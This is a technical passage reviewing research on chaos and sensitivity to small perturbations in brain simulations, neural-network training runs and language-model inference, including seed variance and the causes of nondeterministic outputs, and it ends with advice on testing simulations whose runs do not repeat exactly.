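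Complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams now remove part of the uncertainty about the connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole central brain of a fruit fly from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They modelled every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two cells, and used the predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

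When the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain were activated, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. Experiments in living flies confirmed several of the predictions. For this task, the wiring mattered more than the details of individual neurons.

These predictions are about which cells typically respond, and the model could get them right without matching a real fly's sensitivity to small disturbances. The model's neurons are silent until the researcher stimulates some of them, whereas a living brain is always active. Its leaky neurons also leave out how sharply a spike begins.

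Other researchers train a model on recorded neural activity instead of simulating the biology. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex to natural videos. The network could then predict responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. The work was part of a larger project that also mapped about half a billion synapses in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

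Their measure of accuracy allows for neurons responding differently each time the mouse sees the same video. If the average response to each moment of the video accounts for a share s of a neuron's total variance, a perfect prediction of that average has a correlation of only √s with a single trial. The researchers divide the model's correlation by this ceiling. If s is one half, the ceiling is 0.71, and a model that reaches it gets a perfect score of 1 while leaving half the variance of each trial unexplained. This is a sensible way to score a model of typical responses, but a perfect score doesn't mean the model can forecast what one mouse's neurons will do on the next trial.

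### What a copied brain would share with the original

Some researchers hope to eventually copy an individual brain into a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out several levels of success. One level requires the copy's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. A copy could meet this standard without following the original's trajectory.

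A simulated copy of a brain could hardly follow the original's trajectory for long. Even if someone copied every synapse and the exact state of every neuron, the two brains would experience different molecular noise and, very soon, different input. In the simulated rat cortex, different noise alone made two identical circuits diverge rapidly. The original brain would also diverge from itself just as fast if someone could resume it twice from the same state. We can therefore reasonably require that the copy differ from the original no more than two such runs of the original would differ from each other.

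Over longer periods, the original and the copy might make different choices, learn different things and so end up with different connections, though both could still act in character. A copy with slightly wrong parameters could have the wrong habits from the start, because of errors in the copying rather than chaos.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the original typically responds to disturbances. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a strain of the worm in which every neuron carries both a protein that lets light activate it and an indicator of its activity. Randi, Sharma and colleagues used such worms to measure how signals travel between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). The results differed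 from predictions based on the worm's wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemical signals outside their synapses. A copy built from the wiring alone would therefore get some of the worm's typical responses wrong, no matter how closely its starting state matched the worm's.

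## Perturbed training runs of artificial networks

Nobody can rewind a living brain, but researchers can save a training run, change one number and resume it. The state of the run is the network's weights, θ, and each training step changes them according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ)

The loss ℓ measures the network's error on the current batch of examples. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Many programs also use a running average of earlier gradients, which is then part of the state too. With a fixed seed, training is a deterministic map that a program applies to the weights tens of thousands of times. Paired runs can then show whether two almost identical networks stay alike as they learn.

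### Copying a network in mid-training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied how early in training the outcome is settled. They trained an image classifier partway, made two copies, and finished training each on the images in a different order and with different random alterations.

Comparing the final weights one by one would reveal little, because networks with different weights can do the same thing. The researchers instead tested the networks on the straight line between the two copies. In the network at the midpoint, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two copies. If the error stays low along the whole line, the copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights that work well. If it rises, a ridge separates them. The height of the ridge is the loss barrier:

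B = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are the weights of the two trained networks, and α runs from 0 to 1. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst network between them has a loss of 2.3, which is what guessing among ten classes gives, the barrier is 2.2. Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier in classification error, but later work often uses the loss.

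When the researchers made the copies before any training, all but the smallest network had a high barrier. Both copies worked well, but networks with weights between theirs did no better than random guessing. Copies made later landed in the same basin. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, this happened after 3 per cent of its training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The larger ResNet-50, trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection, needed 20 per cent. To check whether late copies stayed together only because they had less time to separate, the researchers also gave the copies of two networks a full-length run after copying, and found the same barriers.

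In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used the same method and found that the first two to three epochs, or passes through the training set, determine the final basin. They called this early phase "chaotic". But in both studies the copies received different batches until the end of training. Thousands of new disturbances could therefore have separated them, much as different synaptic noise separated the simulated rat circuits, so the results do not necessarily show that training amplifies a single disturbance.

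### One weight in a million

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the other differences between the two copies. Both received the same batches and the same image alterations, and the computer's arithmetic was deterministic. Without a disturbance, the copies were identical at the end of training. The researchers then disturbed one copy once, trained both to the end and measured the barrier. They expressed the size of a disturbance relative to the network's random initial weights.

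In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01 per cent at the start led to a large barrier. The disturbance was still enough when applied to a single weight out of about a million. This change is much smaller than ordinary rounding differences, so two runs with the same seed can end in different basins unless the programmer also fixes the order of the arithmetic.

The sensitivity soon fades. After about 125 of 25,000 training steps (0.5 per cent), the same disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10 per cent of the initial weight scale produced a barrier. A chaotic recurrent network, by contrast, stays sensitive for as long as it runs.

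Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Making the warm-up ten times longer reduced the early sensitivity, and so did using fewer but wider layers. Even the two changes together did not remove the barrier after a disturbance at the start of training. The effects of batch size and of weight decay, which keeps weights small, are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

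A barrier could be an artefact of the order in which neurons are listed. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights are listed in a different order. Averaging it with the original would mix unrelated neurons and could produce a barrier between two equivalent networks. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. The barrier did not shrink. A better algorithm might find an ordering that this one missed, but the copies also differed in how their last layers represented the same images, and this difference was larger where the barrier was higher. The two networks had therefore most likely learned to do the task in different ways.

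### Where the comparison with chaos breaks down

If training were chaotic in the ordinary way, a small difference between two copies would grow exponentially because training steps would repeatedly stretch it. Each step multiplies the difference by the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves in each direction. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the weights and in the barrier, and found it in neither.

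The size of the disturbance also hardly affected how the distance developed. In ordinary chaos, a smaller disturbance takes longer to reach a given size. One possible explanation is that differences grow very quickly at first and then spread slowly, at a pace that no longer depends on how they began.

An earlier experiment fits this idea. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight of a 14-layer network by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points. Because these figures compare accuracies rather than measure the distance between weights, they are not enough to confirm or reject the idea. Kwok and colleagues do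 not determine the cause.

Training does not meet the strict definition of chaos because it ends after a fixed number of steps, as a single pass through the layers does. The update rule also changes as the learning rate falls.

Weights can also separate without any barrier forming. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Very early in this second stage, they disturbed the weights by 0.001 per cent in one test and 1 per cent in another. The final weights were about 39 and 40 units from those of the undisturbed copy, and the barrier was zero both times. Unlike two states in the same flux tube, each disturbed network stayed far from the undisturbed copy even though they shared a basin.

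### When more training makes a network less stable

Developers usually pre-train a network on a large, general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specific task. Since sensitivity falls during training, longer pre-training should make fine-tuning more stable, and it did in the ResNet-50 experiments.

In language models, by contrast, more pre-training sometimes reduced stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the model with the most pre-training. In one of these tasks, the model has to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model with the most pre-training was also the most accurate on this task, at 91 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the model with the least, so low stability need not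 mean poor performance. OLMo-1B, a text generator with about a billion weights, also became less stable with more pre-training when the researchers fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pre-training can fit a model so closely to its original data that the model becomes brittle. They did not test this explanation, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. But the results show that a finding about sensitivity in one stage of training may not hold in the next.

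### The edge of stability

The learning rate helps to determine whether small differences grow. Consider a network with a single weight θ and the loss ½aθ², where a is the curvature. The gradient is aθ, so a training step gives

θ → (1 − ηa)θ

Each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature of the loss. If ηa is below 1, the weight moves steadily towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots zero, but by less each time. If ηa is above 2, it overshoots by more each time, and training fails. The curvature must therefore stay below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Each step multiplies the difference between two copies by the same factor, so the difference also grows when ηa is above 2.

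The sharpness of a real network is the curvature of its loss in the direction where it curves most. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η. Training then becomes unstable, as the simple formula predicts, but the weights do not diverge, and the sharpness stays near the threshold in a regime called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate η, which raises the threshold, made the sharpness climb to the new value. This regime is possible because the curvature of a real network changes as its weights change.

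At the edge, the loss goes up and down over short periods but falls in the long run. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves the same way. They proved that training on it from a large region of starting points ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

Farid trained a small transformer with different step sizes η. At the edge of stability, the curvature was 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η in several directions at once. If the curvature stayed at that level, a difference between two runs in one of these directions would grow by 10 to 28 per cent per step. As the step size increased, a regular alternation between two values gave way to irregular oscillation. This resembles the map x → rx(1 − x), which goes from alternation to chaos as r increases, but irregular oscillation is not enough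 to establish chaos. The experiment also comes from a single-author preprint and used a model small enough to train on a laptop.

The edge of stability can be consistent with the finding that the outcome is settled early, because a network can bounce between the steep walls of a basin without leaving it. Late in training, small differences between two copies may keep growing and shrinking in a few directions while both stay in the same basin. Those differences matter for an exact replay. The experiments also differ in method, since work on the edge of stability typically uses the whole training set at every step, and Kwok and colleagues used small batches.

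### Equal accuracy, different answers

Ending in a different basin matters in practice only if it changes how the network behaves. Summers and Dinneen compared sets of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each set: the initial weights, the order of the images, the random alterations to them, or rounding differences on the graphics processor. Every source had nearly the same effect. The networks were about 90 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two networks from the same set disagreed on about 10.6 per cent of the test images. Changing a single weight by one bit produced roughly as much variation. This explains why the source hardly matters, since any difference, however small, leads to about the same spread.

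Final accuracy also varies among runs that separate late. When the researchers trained the networks identically for 50 of 500 epochs before letting them differ, the accuracies varied almost as much as in runs that differed from the start. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a similar network ended in the same basin if they separated after 3 per cent of training. The architectures and schedules differ, but together the results suggest that networks in the same basin can still make different predictions.

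In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) asked whether some seeds produce better networks than others. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their success was almost entirely luck with particular images.

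He also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks and another by 60.7 per cent. If the two results are independent, 21.97 per cent of networks should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. This independence makes it possible to separate luck from quality. If a share εᵢ of the runs gets image i wrong, and there are n images, luck alone gives the test accuracy a variance of

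(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.149² − 0.145² = 0.0012, whose square root is roughly 0.03 points. That is Jordan's estimate of how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Applying the method to other cases gave very different results:

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited similar data (points) |
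|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The last two rows are for language models of different sizes that Jordan fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The seed made a real difference for the larger one, so it was worth trying several and keeping the best. Doing so would have been pointless for the fully trained image classifier.

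For tasks with two classes, Jordan derived a formula that predicts the spread without repeated runs. The variance is approximately e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. An average error rate of 5 per cent on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the measured spread in 511 tasks. As with the chaotic networks, the statistics are predictable, although nobody can tell in advance which images a particular run will get wrong.

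### Differences outside the test set

The random seed affects a network's accuracy more when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated that the real spread in their accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. The paper reports examples in image recognition, medicine and language processing. In these cases, the data and the training goal don't determine which of the networks results, so it depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed. The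 program itself is still complete, since a fixed seed and exact arithmetic determine every weight.

### Language models trained from different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their initial weights and in how the training text was arranged into batches. Overall accuracy was similar among runs of the same size. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

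Agreement on individual questions was much lower. The researchers measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. The value of κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each question has four equally common answers, c is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5 per cent of questions.

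A similar rise and fall appears in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds quickly become more alike, then diverge sharply, and later slowly converge again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never reconverged. Predictions differed more between seeds for rare words and content words than for common words and grammatical words such as "the".

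As in image classifiers, it makes little difference which random choice varies. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, so the differences between them mean little.

### What small networks leave unknown

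Evidence becomes scarce as models grow, because each additional seed requires another complete training run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights. Scores on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of models with 7 billion weights, but the intermediate versions are not public. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), most results for 3-billion-weight models come from single runs. The paper repeats one important comparison with three seeds. The method's apparent effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have led to the conclusion that the method helped or that it did harm.

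Trends in smaller models do not clearly predict how the largest ones will behave. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree better across seeds, which suggests that scale makes outcomes more uniform. But Jordan found far more variation in BERT-Large than in BERT-Base, and longer pre-training made MultiBERT and OLMo less stable on some tasks. The relation between weights and behaviour also varies. In the small image networks, runs whose final weights were further apart had higher barriers between them, while the fine-tuned BERT models showed little or no such relation.

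The one-weight result comes from an image classifier with about a million weights, and OLMo-1B was tested only during fine-tuning. Testing whether changing one weight can redirect the pre-training of a frontier language model would require two complete runs with identical data and exactly repeatable arithmetic.

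## Repeated runs of language models with fixed weights

A language model with fixed weights often gives different answers to the same prompt. The difference can start with a random choice of words or with rounding errors that vary between runs. Once one word differs, the rest of the answers tend to differ too, because every later word depends on it.

The random choice is deliberate. The model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

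pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice of each token is. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures, a fixed seed guarantees the same text only if the token probabilities are also the same. To choose a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that interval, and takes the token on which the number falls. The seed fixes the random number, but differences in rounding between runs can shift the boundary between two tokens. If the number lies very close to a boundary, it may fall on a different token in the second run.

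### How a greedy run changes

Greedy decoding involves no chance at all, so two greedy runs can differ only because of the arithmetic. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this is not the main cause. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. The order of the additions is normally fixed for a given workload, but the workload depends on other users:

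1. A server groups the requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. In a large batch, each core of the processor can add up whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. This changes how the terms are grouped, and therefore how the result is rounded.
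3. The token scores come out slightly different. Usually this has no effect, because one token is well ahead. If two tokens are nearly tied, they can swap places.
4. The new token becomes part of the text, and the model computes every later token from a different input.

The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a user does not know the other users' requests, so the result looks random to that user.

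A single rounding step can be enough to reverse a model's preference between two tokens whose probabilities differ by six percentage points. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If only two tokens are in contention, a logit lead of 0.125 at T = 1 corresponds to probabilities of 53 and 47 per cent.

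Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other eight.

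The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a program that splits a sum of 1,000 terms can always use pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 in the last piece, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The change also slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used server program adopted the method.

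Exact repeatability can also matter when a model learns from its own answers. One program generates the answers and another computes how to change the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly with a correction, or when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities.

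### How often the final answer changes

Two runs can produce different text and still reach the same answer. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) measured how often rounding changes the answers to 256 school mathematics problems by running each problem in a batch of 16 and again in a batch of eight. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B solved 89 per cent of the problems, and the batch size changed about six of its answers (2.3 per cent).

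The changes were much more frequent in three models that write out long chains of reasoning. Jones sampled their tokens with the random draws fixed for each step, and changing the batch size changed 10.2, 21.5 and 19.9 per cent of their answers. However, Jones had limited the reasoning to 1,536 steps and the answer to 256 tokens, and all 132 changes occurred on problems where the model reached a limit in at least one run. No answer changed on the 477 problems that the models finished within the limits in both runs.

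Giving a model enough space may not make rounding harmless. Problems that finish early are probably easier, so their answers may have been more stable anyway. When Jones raised the limit to 4,096 steps for one of the models, changing the batch size still altered 17.2 per cent of its sampled answers on 128 problems. He notes that the results do not show how often answers change when the reasoning runs to completion.

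### Differences that lie dormant and then jump

These experiments show that small differences can change a text, but chaos in the strict sense also requires tiny differences to grow exponentially on average. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this growth in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They slightly altered the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. They had the model continue greedily from the original and the altered embeddings, and compared the activity of its units at each token.

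In about 90 per cent of pairs, the difference did not grow steadily. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and the distance between their internal activities could shrink, which gave a negative exponent. Then one token changed and the distance jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, and the researchers concede that they cannot robustly estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent because tokens are discrete. They suggest instead counting the tokens before the texts first differ.

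Another of their experiments, which limited how many earlier tokens the model could use, suggests why the difference does not grow steadily. With a medium-sized window, the two texts often never separated, because the runs chose identical tokens until those tokens filled the window and the altered prompt was no longer in it. With a much larger window, the prompt stayed inside and the texts eventually separated. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention, the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier tokens, carries the disturbance forward. But the result also suggests that the disturbance survives because it remains in the prompt, where it can change the choice whenever candidate tokens are nearly tied, whereas in ordinary chaos a difference grows by passing from each state to the next.

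Their case for chaos also relies on the finding that activity in the last layer stayed close to a structure with far fewer dimensions than the number of units, whereas random vectors did not. This comparison has the same weakness as the early searches for chaos in brain recordings, because words in coherent text depend on earlier words, unlike a series of random vectors. A surrogate-data test, like the one researchers applied to EEG recordings, would be fairer.

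The size of the disturbances is a further limitation. The disturbances changed the prompt by between 0.00025 and 0.0005, while rounding inside the network produced a floor of about 0.0005 in the activity of later layers. These numbers measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, to see exponential growth, researchers need a difference that can grow through several powers of ten before it becomes large, and 16-bit arithmetic leaves little room for that.

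### A smooth loop that is chaotic

Jones avoided the problem of discrete tokens by changing the system. At each step, his program takes the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and gives this average to the model as its next input:

x → Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

Here x is the current input, eₜ is the embedding of token t, and pₜ(x) is the probability that the model assigns to that token. If the model gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, the next input is the average of their embeddings, weighted 60 to 40. Each new average replaces the previous one in the position after a fixed prompt, so the text never gets longer. In the model that Jones studied most closely, the state is always a list of 896 numbers, and it can return to earlier values.

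This loop has well-defined Lyapunov exponents, and in many settings the largest is positive. Jones varied the temperature and "steered" the models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their internal activity. Depending on these settings, the loop either repeated a few words forever or continued without repeating. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. With steering, Jones also found chaos in models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Some of the apparent chaos was temporary. In a sample of apparently chaotic cases from one set of runs, 74 per cent were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

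The derivative of the loop shows why temperature matters:

D = (1/T) Σ J

The matrix J describes how the network's final activity responds to a small change in its input. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings, which is large when the model divides its probability between very different tokens. At high temperatures T, the factor 1/T shrinks differences. At low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so Σ almost vanishes. In four long scans without steering, Jones found chaos only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9.

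He then tested whether chaos makes the loop harder to reproduce. In 64-bit arithmetic, he ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice, changing only the batch between runs. The most probable words eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and seven of the repeating ones. When he kept the batch the same, every pair of runs matched to the last digit.

The chaotic loops also separated at about the step predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. In one set of runs, their median exponent was 0.30 per step, so for an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶ the formula for the prediction horizon gives 36.8/0.30, or about 123 steps. But in bfloat16, where rounding errors are a few tenths of a per cent, nearly all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the repeating ones.

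The evidence for chaos in this loop is therefore strong, but Jones says that ordinary text generation is a different system. His results are most relevant to newer methods that feed averages back into a model. He also checked whether chaos in the loop predicts worse answers in ordinary use. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate after prompts that made its loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once he accounted for the problems' difficulty.

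### Stretching from layer to layer

Researchers can also measure how much a single pass through the layers stretches a small difference. Farid did this for two small language models, Pythia-70M with six layers and Pythia-160M with twelve, using versions saved during training. For each layer, he found the direction in which a small disturbance grows most and corrected for the overall growth of the activity. During training, the average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one, so the individual layers became much more sensitive.

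The whole stack of layers changed far less. Its exponent, averaged over the layers and without the correction, rose from 0.87 to a little over 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger. These exponents correspond to a largest possible stretch of about 200 times before training and 1,000 times after, in both models. The most sensitive directions of successive layers do not line up, so when one layer stretches a disturbance strongly, the next stretches it less. If these directions had lined up perfectly in the trained six-layer model, the largest possible stretch would have been more than 100 million times.

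These figures come from eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and they describe the worst direction rather than a typical rounding error. In Jaca and colleagues' larger model, small random disturbances grew in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Both results help explain how an error in the last digit of an early calculation can become large enough to decide a near-tie, but neither establishes chaos, because the pass ends after a fixed number of layers.

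### Why the term does not carry over easily

In one table, Farid's review lists the divergence of nearby texts as measured, citing work by Jones and by Jaca and colleagues. Elsewhere, Farid writes that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation in language models. These statements can both be true because Jaca and colleagues observed divergence in ordinary text without obtaining a reliable exponent, and Jones obtained exponents for a different system.

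Measuring a Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text is difficult for two reasons. First, the definition requires the initial difference to become infinitely small, but two different texts must differ by at least one token. Second, chaotic systems repeatedly return close to earlier states, but the state of a growing text is the whole text, so it never returns to an earlier state. Even when the text revisits a subject or repeats a phrase, the model's input is longer than before.

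Dropping the oldest tokens from the context would keep the state from growing. A greedy run would then have to repeat itself eventually, because it is deterministic and has finitely many possible states. But with the vocabulary and the 3,096-token window that Jaca and colleagues used, the number of possible texts has about 16,000 digits, so the run need not repeat within any practical length.

Discreteness also changes how much longer runs agree when rounding errors shrink. Suppose rounding can shift the gap between the two leading scores by at most ε. The two leading tokens can swap only if the gap is smaller than ε, and if small gaps of every size are about equally common, the chance of a swap at each token is proportional to ε. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, two runs would agree for about 1,000 tokens on average. Making the rounding errors ten times smaller would extend this to about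 10,000 tokens. In a chaotic system, the same improvement adds only a fixed time, ln(10)/λ, to the forecast.

This estimate assumes that rounding errors do not build up as the text gets longer. One could test this assumption by measuring when texts first differ at several levels of precision. If the time until they differ grows in proportion to 1/ε, near-ties are the cause, but if it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, the model amplifies errors as a chaotic system does. The main disturbances that Jaca and colleagues used differed by no more than a factor of two, which is too narrow a range to distinguish these cases.

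The closest parallel in the theory of neural networks is stable chaos in networks of leaky neurons, where tiny disturbances die away but a missing spike makes the activity diverge exponentially. A changed token corresponds to the missing spike. The parallel is loose, because nobody has shown that texts diverge exponentially after the first changed token, and a small change to a prompt's embeddings stays in the context instead of dying away.

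### Loops and shared answers

Some runs also converge. Farid had Pythia-160M and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended up repeating a passage, typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In GPT-2, the smallest lead of the repeated tokens over their rivals had a median of 0.36 points in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the leading token has a single rival, the chance of leaving the loop at that point is

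1/(1 + e^(Δ/T))

where Δ is the lead. At T = 0.5, the chance falls from 33 per cent in the second cycle to 0.9 per cent in the sixth and 0.07 per cent in the twentieth. A text deep in a loop therefore resists both random sampling and rounding errors. At higher temperatures, loops become rare. When Farid sampled 200 tokens at a time, 68 per cent of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop at T = 0.3, 27 per cent at T = 0.5 and none at T = 0.9 or above.

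Newer models can get stuck repeating themselves too. Farid found that at low temperatures a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept repeating the same step of a problem until it ran out of space. He also cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text ended up alternating between two versions, even with random sampling.

Different runs can end up in different loops. With one choice of settings, Jones's smooth loop settled into repeating "is it" from one starting point and "The existence" from another. A forecaster could easily predict the text once it was repeating, but predicting it earlier would require knowing which loop it would reach.

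Texts with different wording can also agree in content. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, since Queens is part of the city. A tendency to converge on the correct answer may also explain some of Jones's results on adding two-digit numbers. He used a method that feeds averages back while the model reasons, and ran each of 96 additions alone and then in a batch with others. Batching changed none of the answers at a setting where one model got 90 of the sums right and another got all 96, but it changed more than half at settings where the models often failed.

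## How to test a network whose runs do not repeat

Programmers usually test software by running it on an input whose correct output they know. If the output differs, the program has an error. This reasoning fails for a network that is sensitive to its starting state, because two correct programs can produce completely different runs. A tester who sees a neuron fire at an unexpected time can't tell whether the program has an error or the computer rounded a sum differently.

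A tester can still check whether a program replays a run exactly, compare two programs over the short period in which they should agree, or compare the statistics of many runs.

### Exact replay

To check whether tidying up a simulation's code changed its results, a programmer can run the old and new versions on the same machine with the same seed and compare every stored value. If even one digit differs, the new version does something different. Chaos makes this test easier because it spreads a small early discrepancy to the whole network. Comparing only the final states will therefore catch almost any early change, whereas in a stable network the discrepancy might have died away.

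A replay can't show that the program was right, because a wrong program repeats its mistakes exactly. The test also stops being useful when the software or hardware changes, since a correct program may then round differently.

### The first part of a run

Two correct programs that start from the same state should agree until about the prediction horizon, which the formula roughly estimates, and will disagree after it. In the example network in which small differences grow by a factor of e every 20 milliseconds, rounding makes the two programs differ by about 10⁻¹⁶ at the start. After 200 milliseconds, the difference should have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹². If the tester finds a difference of 10⁻⁶, the programs must have differed by about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at the start, or by more at some later point. That is hundreds of thousands of times the rounding error, so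 the tester should look for a mistake.

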